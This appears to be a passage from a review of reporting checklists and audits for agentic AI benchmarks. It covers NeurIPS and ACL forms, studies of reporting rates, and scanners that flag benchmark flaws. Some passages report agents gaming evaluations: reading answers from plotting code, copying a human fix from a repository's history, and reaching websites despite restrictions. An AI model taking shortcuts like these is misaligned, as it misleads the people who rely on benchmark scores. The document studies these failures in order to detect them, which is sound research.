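New agentic benchmarks usually belong in a separate NeurIPS track with stricter rules on code and data. Until 2025 the track was called Datasets and Benchmarks. NeurIPS (2026) explains in a blog post that the new name puts "evaluations" first because researchers' disagreements often come from how they designed, ran and reported an evaluation. The track is now also open to audits of existing benchmarks, failed replications and studies of evaluation methods, and a paper doesn't have to introduce a better model.

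The NeurIPS (2026) call for papers requires code at submission if the main contribution is something reusable that reviewers have to inspect, such as a benchmark suite or an evaluation environment. The code must be documented and executable, and reviewers must be able to get it without asking the authors. NeurIPS can reject a paper without review if it breaks these rules. Analytical or conceptual papers may leave out code if they give enough detail to judge the claims.

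New datasets need a long-term host and a description in Croissant, a machine-readable format for documenting data. In 2026 the description also had to cover responsible use, including known biases and sensitive information. According to the NeurIPS (2026) FAQ, a benchmark that consists only of an environment is exempt from the data rules but must follow the code rules. Most agentic benchmarks also include new tasks, which presumably count as new data. Authors may keep some tasks private to prevent contamination, but the public tasks must be the paper's main contribution.

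Reviewers get a list of checks for each type of paper. For benchmark papers, NeurIPS (2026) tells them to assess the task design and the evaluation setup, and to consider whether another team could re-run the benchmark from the paper. If the authors submitted no code, reviewers have to decide whether their explanation is convincing. For datasets, reviewers also receive an automated report on whether the links work and the Croissant fields are complete.

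The instructions on code are somewhat inconsistent. The call requires it for benchmark suites, but in the reviewers' list for benchmark papers it is only "strongly encouraged". Under the much stricter list for evaluation tools, reviewers are to reject a paper without code unless its authors have a convincing reason. Anyone submitting an agentic benchmark should follow the call, since they can't know which instruction their reviewers will apply.

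The track's guidance doesn't specifically cover testing agents. Its section on agents bans reviewers from using agents, or any language model, to write reviews. Reviewers don't have to check whether an agent that does nothing gets a passing score or whether agents can reach the answers, and the automated report checks only the data's documentation. A benchmark with the τ-bench fault could therefore pass every listed check, although a careful reviewer might still find the fault when judging the task design. Authors can include a completed ABC in the appendix, but the track doesn't require one.

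### Where the ACL form differs

Papers submitted through the reviewing system of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) must include the Responsible NLP Research Checklist. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) reprints its 23 questions. Five each introduce a group, such as the question of whether the authors ran computational experiments, and the other 18 cover the details.

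For agents, the most useful difference is in question C3, which asks about error bars and also whether readers can tell if a result is a maximum, a mean or a single run. An author who reports the best of five runs would have to disclose this to answer yes truthfully. Under the NeurIPS checklist, the same author could describe the error bars correctly without making clear that the result is the best of five.

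Question C4 on the ACL form asks for the implementation and settings of existing packages, including those used for evaluation, which could reasonably cover a borrowed harness or grader. C1 asks for the number of parameters and the computing budget, for example in GPU hours. Authors who use a closed model often can't report the number of parameters, and tokens would be a better measure of the computing budget. The form also asks about AI assistants used for coding or writing. NeurIPS doesn't require authors to declare this use if it didn't affect the core method.

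### Who checks, and whether "no" is acceptable

NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review, but authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a reason. NeurIPS lists the cost of computing error bars as an acceptable reason, so a team that could afford only one run of an expensive agent can say so. However, the guidelines warn that reviewers will not take a "no" well on the questions about claims and reproducibility. A missing code release can't be the sole reason for rejection unless the code is central to the contribution.

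"N/A" is harder to interpret because NeurIPS defines it as either "not applicable" or "not available". Authors could use it if they never ran a human baseline or if they lost their token logs, and readers can tell which only from the one-sentence justification.

No one is assigned to check every answer. The template tells authors that reviewers will treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but the NeurIPS handbook only invites reviewers to use it as a tool. Reviewers also have limited means to check the answers, since repeating an agent evaluation may cost thousands of dollars. Publication adds some accountability because readers can later compare the answers with the paper.

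### Acceptance rates are weak evidence that the forms work

Early studies found that papers with more "yes" answers were often more likely to be accepted. The checklist could have improved those papers, but careful or well-funded teams may simply write better papers and have more to report.

Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 checklists from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. They grouped submissions by the number of "yes" answers and found that this number explained 53% of the variation in acceptance rates between groups. The figure is a poor guide to individual papers, because grouping averages out most of the differences between them. For a typical question, submissions that answered "yes" had an acceptance rate 0.9 percentage points above the average.

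Submissions with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than the trend predicted. At EMNLP 2020, for instance, their acceptance rate was 9.9 percentage points below average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors clicked through the form without reading it, which would mean that reviewers judged the papers rather than the number of ticked boxes.

The pattern also differed between conferences. At NeurIPS 2019, Pineau and colleagues found that papers answering "yes" had higher acceptance rates on many questions, but so did papers answering "not applicable" on some questions about figures and tables. They warn that a paper's topic or the reviewers' expectations could explain such associations.

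### What happened to reporting

To find out whether a form changes what authors report, researchers need to compare papers from before and after its introduction. The NeurIPS 2019 programme offers such a comparison for code. Pineau and colleagues give the share of papers with code under three policies:

| Conference | Policy on code | At submission | Final version |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Optional | – | Under 50% |
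| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected for accepted papers with new algorithms | 40% | 74.4% |

The increase at NeurIPS is large, but the conference introduced the checklist and the new code policy in the same year. ICML, which had a code policy, reached 67% a year before it adopted the checklist, so the policy or a general trend towards sharing code probably explains much of the rise. Pineau and colleagues report no conclusive evidence of an effect on the quality of papers.

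They also found that the checklist answers were not always reliable. At least one reviewer confirmed that code was provided for 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had provided it. Some of the remaining authors may have answered wrongly, or their reviewers may have missed the link. Where code was available, reviewers reported looking at it in 2,255 of 5,298 cases and finding it useful in 1,315. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for evaluating the paper.

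Magnusson and colleagues offer the best available evidence on other kinds of reporting. An earlier study had checked 50 papers from EMNLP 2018 by hand for ten items, such as hyperparameters and running time. In the later checklists, accepted papers had higher reporting rates for eight of the ten. The increase may not reflect better reporting, because researchers checked the old papers themselves, while the newer rates rely on what authors claimed about their own papers.

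That difference alone could produce an apparent improvement. If 70% of authors claim to report an item and reviewers can confirm 71.5% of those claims, as they did for code at NeurIPS, the confirmed rate is only 50%. The earlier sample also had only 50 papers, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Reporting may well have improved, but it is unclear by how much, or how much of the change came from the checklist.

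Any gain seems to have levelled off quickly. After excluding differences caused by changes to the form, Magnusson and colleagues found that answers to a typical question differed by at most 2.2 points on average between the four conferences. About 46% of submissions claimed to link to code, but they estimate that the true figure was closer to 33%, based on the confirmation rate from NeurIPS.

### How carefully authors filled in the 2025 forms

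Magnusson and colleagues had recommended making the answers public to increase accountability. EMNLP did so for all accepted papers in 2025, which allowed Jinnath and Zhao to examine 3,214 checklists with 73,922 answers. They used a language model to extract the answers and found only three errors when they checked 71 of the papers by hand.

At least one answer contradicted another in 15.5% of the main-track checklists and 18.1% of those for Findings, a separate track for papers that miss the main conference. The abstract gives 6% for all checklists, which doesn't match either figure. Some authors said they had neither used nor created any datasets, code or models, then said they had documented them. Software could prevent these contradictions by disabling the detailed questions after a "no" to the general one, as Jinnath and Zhao recommend.

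They also looked at 2,074 cases in which authors should have explained a "no". In about 45% of them, the explanation was missing (213 cases) or had ten words or fewer (721 cases). The missing explanations are clearly inadequate, but word count is a poor test of the short ones. For example, "The provider does not disclose the model's size" has eight words and fully explains why an agent paper gives no parameter count.

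Making the answers public evidently didn't prevent careless ones, but without private checklists from the same year to compare, we can't tell whether it helped. Jinnath and Zhao didn't test whether the sections cited after a "yes" contained the promised information, though they noticed some that didn't. For example, some papers cited a limitations section as their discussion of risks when it covered only technical problems.

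### The 2024 checklist assistant

NeurIPS tried another approach in 2024 by giving authors feedback before they submitted. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) built a tool that sent the paper to GPT-4 once for each of the 15 questions, together with the author's answer and justification. The model looked for discrepancies and suggested improvements, and only the submitting authors saw the results.

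Volunteer authors made 234 submissions to the trial, including repeats. Of the 63 people who completed surveys before and after using the tool, about 70% found it useful and the same share planned to revise their paper or checklist, though their expectations had been even higher. Inaccurate feedback came up in 20 of the 52 survey responses that described problems, and excessive strictness in 14. In one case, the model incorrectly treated a study as involving human subjects because of the word "interpretability".

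The tool also gave authors little help in deciding what to fix first. It marked at least 8 of the 15 answers as needing improvement in every submission, and 12 or more in over half of them. It read only the first 15,000 words of a paper and ignored external links, so it would have missed a harness description in an appendix past that limit or in a linked code repository.

In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper twice. They changed at least one justification in 39 of these and at least one answer in 22. More than half of the revised justifications at least doubled in length. This shows authors responded to the feedback, but a longer justification doesn't necessarily mean the paper itself contains more information. The study had no control group, and Goldberg and colleagues don't claim that the tool caused the changes.

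They also tested whether authors could fool the assistant. When they had an AI rewrite the justifications with invented details, the assistant became significantly more lenient, even though the papers hadn't changed. A conference that used such a tool to screen submissions could reward authors for persuasive answers. The error rates from this trial are out of date because GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, but newer models would need the same test before a conference relied on them.

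ConfReady, a tool from 2025, retrieves passages from a paper and helps authors draft their checklist answers. NeurIPS (2026) planned an experiment with reviewers for its 2026 main track. It would randomly assign each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no language model, a model with little guidance, or a model with structured guidance. The experiment is about how reviewers work with a model, so it won't show whether the checklist improves what authors report.

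## How often authors report what the checklists ask

Authors can adopt a voluntary checklist for agents by citing it, publishing a completed copy, or reporting the information it covers, and none of these implies the others. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific visualisation tasks, cites the ABC and uses the checklist's two kinds of validity in its own study, which is much less than answering the items. The AgentBench paper counted its failures by type in 2023, almost two years before the ABC existed.

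Three studies from 2026 measured how often papers report the information covered by the checklists, whether or not the papers name one. The studies cover different papers and mostly different fields, so their rates can't be averaged.

### Twelve benchmark papers, scored field by field

In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored eight papers that introduced agentic benchmarks on the five fields of their run schema. For comparison, they also scored four papers on older static benchmarks, in which a model answers questions or writes short programs without acting in an environment. As before, each field scores 1 if disclosed, 0.5 if partly disclosed and 0 if absent.

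| Paper | Benchmark | Harness | Inference | Cost | Failures | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentBench | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| WebArena | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| VisualWebArena | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Mind2Web | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| OSWorld | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| MLE-bench | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| SWE-bench | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
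| GAIA | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| **Mean, agentic** | **0.56** | **0.44** | **0.56** | **0.00** | **0.31** | **0.38** |
| MBPP (static) | 1 | – | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| HumanEval (static) | 1 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| MMLU (static) | 1 | – | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| GSM8K (static) | 1 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| **Mean, static** | **1.00** | **–** | **0.50** | **0.50** | **0.62** | **0.66** |

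Averaging the fields gives the scores of the SWE-bench and AgentBench papers:

SWE-bench: (0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.20

AgentBench: (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.70

The SWE-bench paper earns half marks for the benchmark because it gives the number of tasks and the rule for counting a task as solved, but no release tag or grader version. It gets no marks for cost because it doesn't report what running the models on the tasks cost, only that training its own model took 20 hours on four GPUs. The AgentBench paper also gets no marks for cost because it reports roughly 4,000 and 13,000 model calls, but no tokens, dollars or running time.

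None of the eight agent papers received any credit for reporting cost, and none identified its software environment by a container digest. Seven of them describe the harness in some form, often in an appendix, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi consider publishing a digest the most obvious single improvement. They found no false statements in any of the twelve papers and gave zeros only for missing information.

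They suggest that the agent papers score lower partly because of the harness field, which the static benchmarks don't have. But the agent papers average 0.44 on that field, so dropping it would lower their overall average from 0.38 to 0.36. The gap comes from cost, the benchmark's version and task list, and the failure breakdown.

The comparison on cost is also uneven. MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, got full marks because its paper reports the computing power and carbon emissions of training, while SWE-bench got a zero for the same kind of information. If MBPP also got a zero, the average for static benchmarks would fall from 0.66 to 0.59. That is still well above the agent papers' average, but with only four static papers, the size of the gap doesn't mean much.

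### How far another auditor could move the scores

One auditor scored each paper in a single pass, although the two researchers discussed some borderline cases. They estimate that a second auditor could reasonably score two or three cells in the table differently. If three cells for agent papers all changed by half a point in the same direction, the average would fall to 0.34 or rise to 0.41, so the overall result would be similar.

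Individual scores are less stable. The codebook allows half marks for a structured count of model calls, which would raise AgentBench's score to 0.80. Scoring AgentBench's inference settings more strictly would lower it to 0.60. SWE-bench would score 0.25 if its harness were marked "not applicable". It would score 0.38, almost twice the published figure, if it also got full marks for stating its sampling method and number of attempts, as the codebook's wording seems to allow.

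The audit applies its scoring rule inconsistently across the failure column. It gave SWE-bench a zero because its discussion of failures has no counts, but it gave half marks to papers that it describes as having useful qualitative analysis without structured counts. Applying the SWE-bench rule to WebArena, VisualWebArena and Mind2Web would reduce the average for agent papers to 0.34.

The zero for cost is based partly on incomplete evidence. The web versions of the OSWorld and MLE-bench papers failed to load properly, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored both from the abstract and the code repository. Papers are more likely to give token counts and running times in the experiments section or an appendix, so these two zeros show only that the abstracts and repositories don't give the cost.

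Under the codebook, a paper gets full marks for cost if it gives a token count or a running time for the evaluation. If one of these two papers contains such a figure, the average for cost becomes 0.13 and the overall average 0.40. If both do, the averages become 0.25 and 0.43. The finding that agent papers don't report cost is based on only six papers read in full, one of them a borderline case. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend that anyone repeating the audit also use the PDFs, which would show whether these two papers report cost.

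The researchers planned to score fifteen papers but scored twelve. They dropped one because they couldn't get enough of its text, and they left out OpenAI's announcement of SWE-bench Verified because its web page was blocked. They say their results describe only these twelve papers, and they think a representative audit would need 50 to 100 papers and a second auditor.

All eight agent papers appeared in 2023 or 2024, before the ABC and before any of the forms for describing an agent run, so the audit can't show whether authors adopted these checklists. It is useful as a baseline, and the same codebook could be applied to papers from 2026 to see whether reporting has changed.

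Some newer papers would do better on cost. *BankerToolBench*, from April 2026, reports that one GPT-5.2 run cost $1.10 in the harness OpenCode and $2.32 in OpenHands. With Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were $2.00 and $2.60. It lists the automated grader's cost separately, at about $0.50 per task, and explains that a third harness, Goose, doesn't expose its costs. It also sorts its best agent's failures into four categories and gives the percentage in each. This is only one paper, so it doesn't show that benchmark papers in general have improved.

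The audit also leaves out papers that run a new agent on an existing benchmark. Leaderboard readers care most about these papers, which can differ from benchmark papers in what they report. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect, but did not check, that a 2025 paper with a SWE-bench score would report more about its harness than the original SWE-bench paper did, since by then the harness was often the main contribution.

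### Cost in a sample of 1,312 papers

*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, examines what a government office would need from a benchmark before relying on an agent. Its criteria, derived from research on public administration, are that the tasks should be realistic, form part of a larger process and resemble public-sector work, and that the benchmark should measure cost and fairness as well as success.

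A January 2026 study covered 1,312 papers found by searching a preprint server and the proceedings of major conferences for "LLM", "benchmark" and "agent". An open-weight language model, gpt-oss-120b, screened the papers and classified them by each criterion. By its classification, 20.7% of the papers measured cost, 1.9% measured fairness and 77.6% measured neither. One paper measured both, and no benchmark met all the criteria.

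"Cost" is broad here, because the model had to answer yes if the benchmark measured computing resources, time or money. A paper that reports only how many minutes each task took would count, but a buyer couldn't estimate a bill from that. The share of papers with both token counts and a dollar figure is probably well below 20.7%, though the study doesn't report it.

This rate is compatible with the smaller audit, in which none of the eight papers reported cost. If each paper had a 20.7% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of the eight would do so is 0.793⁸, or about 16%. The calculation is only a rough guide because the eight papers were not a random sample, but it shows that the audit's result doesn't establish that authors never report cost. The larger study gives the better estimate for the field as a whole.

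The weak point of the study by Rystrøm and colleagues is the classification. They hand-labelled 54 papers, with two people assigned to each, and revised their definitions over three rounds. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100% for perfect agreement and 0% for agreement no better than chance. For cost, agreement was 64.4% between the human labellers and 100% between the language model and the human labels.

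The perfect result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers, to get reliable labels, kept only the items on which both people agreed, which removes the hardest cases. The remaining set also seems to have been small. The model's positive rates for the five criteria were 6.1%, 9.1%, 15.2%, 27.3% and 63.6%, which all fit a set of 33 papers. If so, only two of the papers reported cost. The model classified both correctly, but two papers are too few to estimate how many mistakes it made among the hundreds it classified later.

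It is also unclear whether the model had the full text of each paper when it checked for cost reporting. The researchers downloaded the full texts, but their published prompts for screening benchmarks and for judging whether tasks are realistic describe the input as a title and an abstract, and the prompt for cost doesn't specify the input. Authors seldom put token counts in an abstract, so if the model had only abstracts here too, the true rate could be much higher than 20.7%.

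### Autonomous research agents release code more often than seeds or traces

Some agents carry out research, from choosing an idea to running experiments and writing the paper. Readers of such work need to know more than a benchmark score, because a system might produce fifty results and present only the best one, or claim that an idea is new without having searched the literature.

In August 2026, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, proposed a reporting checklist for these systems and measured how many already met part of it. Their search produced 125 candidates after they removed duplicates. They included 35 works and coded 26 from the full text, of which 24 described systems that someone could run. These are the five items they measured:

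| Item | Evidence the checklist asks for | Systems counted as meeting it |
|---|---|---:|
| Points where people step in | A list of them | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Code | A repository that runs | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Attempts and selection | Number of attempts and the rule for choosing a result | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Seeds or execution traces | Material that allows a re-run | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| Check for novelty | The method and a sampled check | 9 of 24 (38%) |

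The survey proposes three more items but doesn't measure how often papers report them. Under these items, authors should say where the baseline came from and how much they tuned it, show that the system judging a result isn't the one that produced it, and register hypotheses with a timestamp before testing them. The checklist has no item on what a run cost, although the survey discusses cost elsewhere as a gap in reporting.

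When developers release a system's code but not its runs, readers can inspect the program and perhaps run it again, but they can't see how it arrived at the published result. The difference between the share of systems with released code and the share with released runs is large enough to matter even in a small sample.

The percentages are based on looser criteria than those in the middle column of the table. Ding and colleagues recorded whether code was public but did not test whether it ran, so 83% is an upper limit for "a repository that runs". All nine systems with a novelty check used an automated literature search. According to the survey, no system documents an independently validated check, so probably none of them meets the full requirement.

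The requirement for traces is even further from what authors provide. The checklist's instructions define a trace as a seed and a record of the prompts, tool calls, model and outputs. In the survey's table of coded systems, three release seeds and eight release traces, but only two, AI Scientist and E2E AI Research, release both. Counting only those two would give a rate of 8% instead of 38%.

The 88% for human involvement is the share of systems with at least one point where a person steps in, not the share of papers that disclose the human role. The other three systems run without help once started, so a paper that correctly reports "no human involvement" is counted as failing to disclose it. A better measure would count every paper that makes the human role clear, including papers where there is none.

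Five of the 24 systems satisfy all five items as measured: ChemCrow, SWIF2T, AI Scientist, AI Scientist-v2, and E2E AI Research. Five of the eight systems from before 2025 released seeds or traces, compared with four of the 16 from 2025 and 2026, so newer systems don't appear to be more open about their runs. With so few systems, the drop could easily be due to which ones the search found.

The survey's 24 systems include five from fields such as chemistry and materials science, added for comparison. Without those five, 42% of systems release seeds or traces and 89% release code, so including them doesn't explain the low rate for seeds and traces.

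It is uncertain how reliable the coding is. One person coded the full texts. A second person, who had not seen the first person's answers, recoded ten of the systems using only the abstracts. The two agreed on released artifacts in 90% of cases, and on novelty checks and selection rules in 60%. Ding and colleagues therefore treat the rates for novelty and selection as rough indications.

The high agreement on artifacts is a little puzzling. The study used full texts because abstracts rarely mention code, prompts or seeds, so a second coder with only abstracts should have struggled most with the question about artifacts. Only a second reading of the full texts would show whether the rates for code and traces are right.

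### Published answers to the ABC

No published study appears to have measured how many new agentic benchmarks come with a completed ABC. The closest evidence is Zhu and colleagues' assessment of ten benchmarks that were already public, which met 54% of the 13 reporting items on average. For eight of the ten, the developers did not acknowledge weaknesses in the benchmark's design or implementation. Like the twelve-paper audit, this assessment describes reporting before the checklist came out.

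Citation counts wouldn't show how often authors report what the checklists ask. Authors may cite the ABC for a definition, for one of its examples of a broken benchmark, or as related work. Ding and colleagues, for instance, cite the twelve-paper audit as evidence that agent evaluations leave out details, which doesn't show whether anyone has filled in the audit's manifest. Authors can also follow a checklist's advice without citing it.

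At least three benchmark papers from 2026 include a self-assessment against the ABC. TreasuryQA Bench reports its assessment item by item, and the other two papers give theirs in prose.

*BankerToolBench* claims in a three-paragraph statement to satisfy all relevant criteria, but doesn't list the items its developers considered relevant. Other parts of the paper contain evidence for items the statement omits, including a detailed account of how bankers reviewed each task, but readers have to match this evidence to the checklist themselves.

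The short form leaves open, for example, whether agents are isolated from the answers. The developers have published the grading criteria for the tasks and some model solutions. Every run takes place in an isolated sandbox, and the prompt tells agents not to search the public internet, but the self-assessment doesn't say whether the sandbox blocks such searches. This matters because agents in TreasuryQA Bench reached outside websites even though its developers had turned off web search. Answering this item separately would have required the developers to explain what, apart from the instruction, stops an agent from looking up the answers.

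The item on language-model judges shows how a justified "yes" can hide useful detail. The developers tested their grader on 13 tasks with 1,356 criteria. It agreed with the final human verdict 88.2% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 84.6% of the time. The developers base their claim that the grader is more consistent than a second human grader on these two figures. But the two human graders agreed with the final verdict 90.9% and 85.8% of the time, so the language-model grader falls between them. This comparison somewhat favours the human graders, because their grades helped determine the verdict.

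The grader also passed 18.6% of the criteria that people had failed, and 39.6% of those about following instructions. The developers report these numbers in another appendix, but someone who reads only the self-assessment would see that the benchmark satisfies the item without learning that the grader is lenient. An answer of "partly", with a pointer to the error rates, would have been more informative.

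*Automating ML for Science*, from October 2026, is more open about its main weakness, the lack of a human-researcher baseline. The agents had eight GPUs and 12 hours for each run, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the published models by 10.4% on average. Without a human baseline, readers can't tell whether a researcher with the same hardware and time would have gained 2% or 30%.

The paper also shows that publishing a completed ABC doesn't guarantee that the details of a run are reported. According to its main text, the agents ran in the "latest stable release" of each company's command-line tool, at the highest reasoning setting. Because the latest release changes over time, someone reading the paper a year later would need a version number or a date to identify the software. The ABC has no item for either, so a complete self-assessment can still leave the harness unclear.

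*SciVisAgentBench* uses the ABC more loosely. To support task validity, its developers list the abilities that visualisation agents need and label each task with the abilities it tests. For outcome validity, they compare a language-model judge's grades with human grades and test how robust the judge is. The list of abilities helps show that the tasks cover the relevant abilities, but most of the ABC's task-validity items concern other problems, such as answers that agents can reach, leftover data from earlier runs and unsolvable tasks. Authors can therefore write a careful section on task validity without having checked for shortcuts.

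*A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which generates harder tasks for agent benchmarks such as τ-bench, includes the full NeurIPS checklist, with an answer and a justification for each question. A reader needs only a few minutes to check the answer on whether the abstract matches the results, because the justification lists the paper's three contributions, gives the sections that support them, and points to the section that qualifies the results on another benchmark, AppWorld.

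Authors could print the ABC the same way, with one row per item and a section number in each row. Most of the work would be finding the evidence, which they need anyway to claim that their benchmark passes.

The three self-assessments can't show how well agentic benchmarks in general meet the ABC, because their authors volunteered and people who expect to do badly have little reason to publish the result. To estimate this fairly, someone would need to assess a random sample of new benchmarks by the same rules, including benchmarks that never mention the checklist.

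## Checking the answers and producing them automatically

Authors who complete a checklist are assessing their own work, and they can honestly answer "yes" on weak evidence. For example, one team might tick the ABC's item on keeping agents away from the answers because it has read a hundred rollouts, and another because its prompt tells agents not to look. Authors are also likely to miss some faults. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, observe that experts who write tasks take important context for granted, so they leave out set-up details without noticing.

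In 2026 several groups tried to get around this by having software inspect the benchmark or fill in the fields.

### What a reviewer can verify

| Source | What a reviewer can check there |
|---|---|
| The paper | Number of tasks and attempts, what the error bars cover, who the human experts were, whether the authors report a trivial agent's score |
| The repository | Tool versions, container digest, the grader's rules, whether reference solutions exist, whether the tests sit where an agent can read them |
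| A run, or its rollout records | Whether the reference solutions pass, what an idle agent scores, whether tools stay available, whether agents reach the answers |

Reviewers need both the paper and the repository even for simple facts. For the web benchmark Mind2Web, Moghadasi and Ghaderi found more detail on methods in the paper than in the repository. They report the reverse for OSWorld and MLE-bench, but they had read only those papers' abstracts.

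Wang and colleagues measured how much a reviewer misses by reading only a task's files and not its rollouts. Their auditing agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, inspects the task's instructions, environment and tests, and in a second mode also reads recorded rollouts. From the files alone, the agent found on average 53% of the major problems it found when it also had the rollouts, with a range of 29% to 63% across benchmarks. It found leaked tests and ambiguous descriptions mainly in the files, and environments that had changed since release only in the rollouts.

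### Turning ABC items into scans

A July 2026 study by Mohl and colleagues took the use of rollouts further by building scanners for particular ABC items. A scanner here is a language model that reads an agent's transcript (its messages, tool calls and their results) and grades it against a rubric. The researchers chose the ABC over both a five-dimension quality scorecard and an evaluation factsheet because it was the most comprehensive framework they found and the only one of the three written specifically for agents.

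They left out the 13 reporting items, which concern how developers communicate about a benchmark, not how they design or use it. For each of the other 30, they asked whether a violation could appear in a transcript and whether a person or a scanner could confirm it. Eleven items suited scanning well. For another eleven, transcripts could supply some evidence, but other methods seemed better. They excluded the remaining eight.

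Some exclusions make sense, such as tool versions, which anyone can look up in the documentation. The scanners also exclude all three items on checking an environment's final state, because the transcript usually doesn't include the database. This leaves a gap. The fault that let an idle agent pass τ-bench tasks involves this kind of check, so the scanners would probably miss the ABC's best-known finding.

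Mohl and colleagues made four scanners from the eleven suitable items. The scanners check for access to the answers, failing tools, unclear answer formats and answers that an agent could guess. Each scanner gives a grade from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a flaw that changes whether the agent passes), and a grade of 2 or more counts as a flag.

The team developed the prompts on transcripts that people had already graded, along with artificial examples of each flaw. They then froze the scanners and ran them on new transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, CORE-Bench, KernelBench, CVE-Bench and a later version of τ-bench. People graded 742 of the results, with flagged transcripts deliberately overrepresented, and the researchers reweighted the figures to correct for this. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the scanning. If a flag from either model counts, the results are:

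| Scanner | Flawed transcripts caught | Clean transcripts flagged | Share of flags that were false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Access to the answers | 75% | 20% | 63% |
| Unclear answer format | 61% | 13% | 70% |
| Guessable answers | 93% | 17% | 42% |
| Failing tools | 78% | 17% | 85% |

The last two columns differ so much because real flaws are rare. The figures for failing tools imply that about 4% of transcripts had this flaw. In 1,000 transcripts, the scanners would catch about 29 of 37 real cases but also flag about 164 clean transcripts. A stricter rule, which averages the two models' grades and rounds down, cuts the false alarms for answer access from 63% to 36%, but it catches only 39% of the flawed transcripts.

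These figures are rough. There were only 10 confirmed cases of failing tools. The scanner caught 9 of them, and the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from 45% to 100%. The human graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have biased their grades towards it. The team didn't try hard to optimise the scanners, though, and regards the results as a lower bound. Newer models would probably do better.

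The confirmed flaws are convincing. One CORE-Bench task tells the agent to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. The agent found the labels in the plotting code without running the scripts. Other CORE-Bench answers were easy to guess, such as a p-value of "<0.05". The grader also rejected "light blue" where it expected "blue". Mohl and colleagues believe they were the first to report that agents could guess or look up CORE-Bench answers. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent searched the project's history, found the human fix for its task and copied it, including the comments.

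Many false alarms came from missing context about a benchmark's purpose. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves out software packages because installing them is part of the task, but the GPT-5.4 scanner often reported the missing packages as a tool failure. In the customer-service benchmark, it reported a leaked answer when a simulated customer mentioned an order number. A benchmark's developers could dismiss such flags in seconds, but an outsider might need to read the documentation first.

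### What a clean scan is worth

If scanners flag nothing, a benchmark may still contain a shortcut, because agents don't always use the shortcuts available to them. To create artificial examples, Mohl and colleagues put the correct solution in the agent's instructions and told the agent not to reveal it. The transcripts rarely showed that the agent had been given the solution. Some agents ignored it, tried to solve the problem themselves and failed. The researchers suggest combining scanners with agents that deliberately try to cheat.

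They also calculated how many transcripts someone has to read before "we found nothing" means much. Suppose a share *p* of transcripts contains a flaw and the reader notices a share *s* of those. The chance of finding none in *n* transcripts is

(1 − *ps*)^*n*

To rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 0.05 when *p* is 0.05. A person who notices 80% of flaws needs to read about 75 transcripts, and a scanner that detects half needs about 120. The calculation assumes that the transcripts are independent and that someone has removed the false alarms, and the result applies only to the model that produced the transcripts. Authors could still use the calculation to justify a "yes" on isolation much better than most do now, by stating how many transcripts they read and what they found.

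Wang and colleagues' review was much broader but less detailed. Their agent read the files of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks, or 20.6% for benchmarks of agents and tool use. When people checked 56 of the major findings, 73% were right and another 18% partly right. If those shares held for all the major findings, the overall rate would be about 19% counting only fully right findings, or 23% including partly right ones.

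The agent also misses problems. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed fixes for 21 substantive issues, and the agent found 14 of them fully and three partly. It had rollouts to read in that test, so it might have found fewer from the files alone.

### Having the harness write the manifest

Moghadasi and Ghaderi want software to produce disclosures automatically. In their audit of twelve papers, every score of zero was for missing information that the authors' template hadn't asked for. They conclude that stricter reviewing won't help much, because reviewers can't check information that was never reported. A harness already handles most of the relevant facts, including the model's name, the step limit, the tools and the date, so it could save them after every run.

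Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide patches for two open-source projects, SWE-agent and BrowserGym. Each is about 30 lines long and adds a function call that writes a run manifest at the end of a run. Once a patch is in place, producing another manifest takes almost no work. The manifest is also useful to the team, for example when someone needs to find out which settings produced last month's score. The patches are demonstrations, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't report a trial in which other teams used them.

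Software can record the facts of an evaluation, but a person has to explain the decisions behind them. For example, a harness can log that the agent attempted 477 of 500 tasks, but not why the team left out the other 23.

### A common format for results

Manifests are easier to use if everyone's look alike. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, present a common format for results of any kind, with a public database. Each record has up to five parts:

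| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Source | Who reported the result, and whether they developed the model |
| Model | Name, developer, and the provider or software that ran it |
| Settings | Temperature, token limit and other options; for agents also tools and sandbox |
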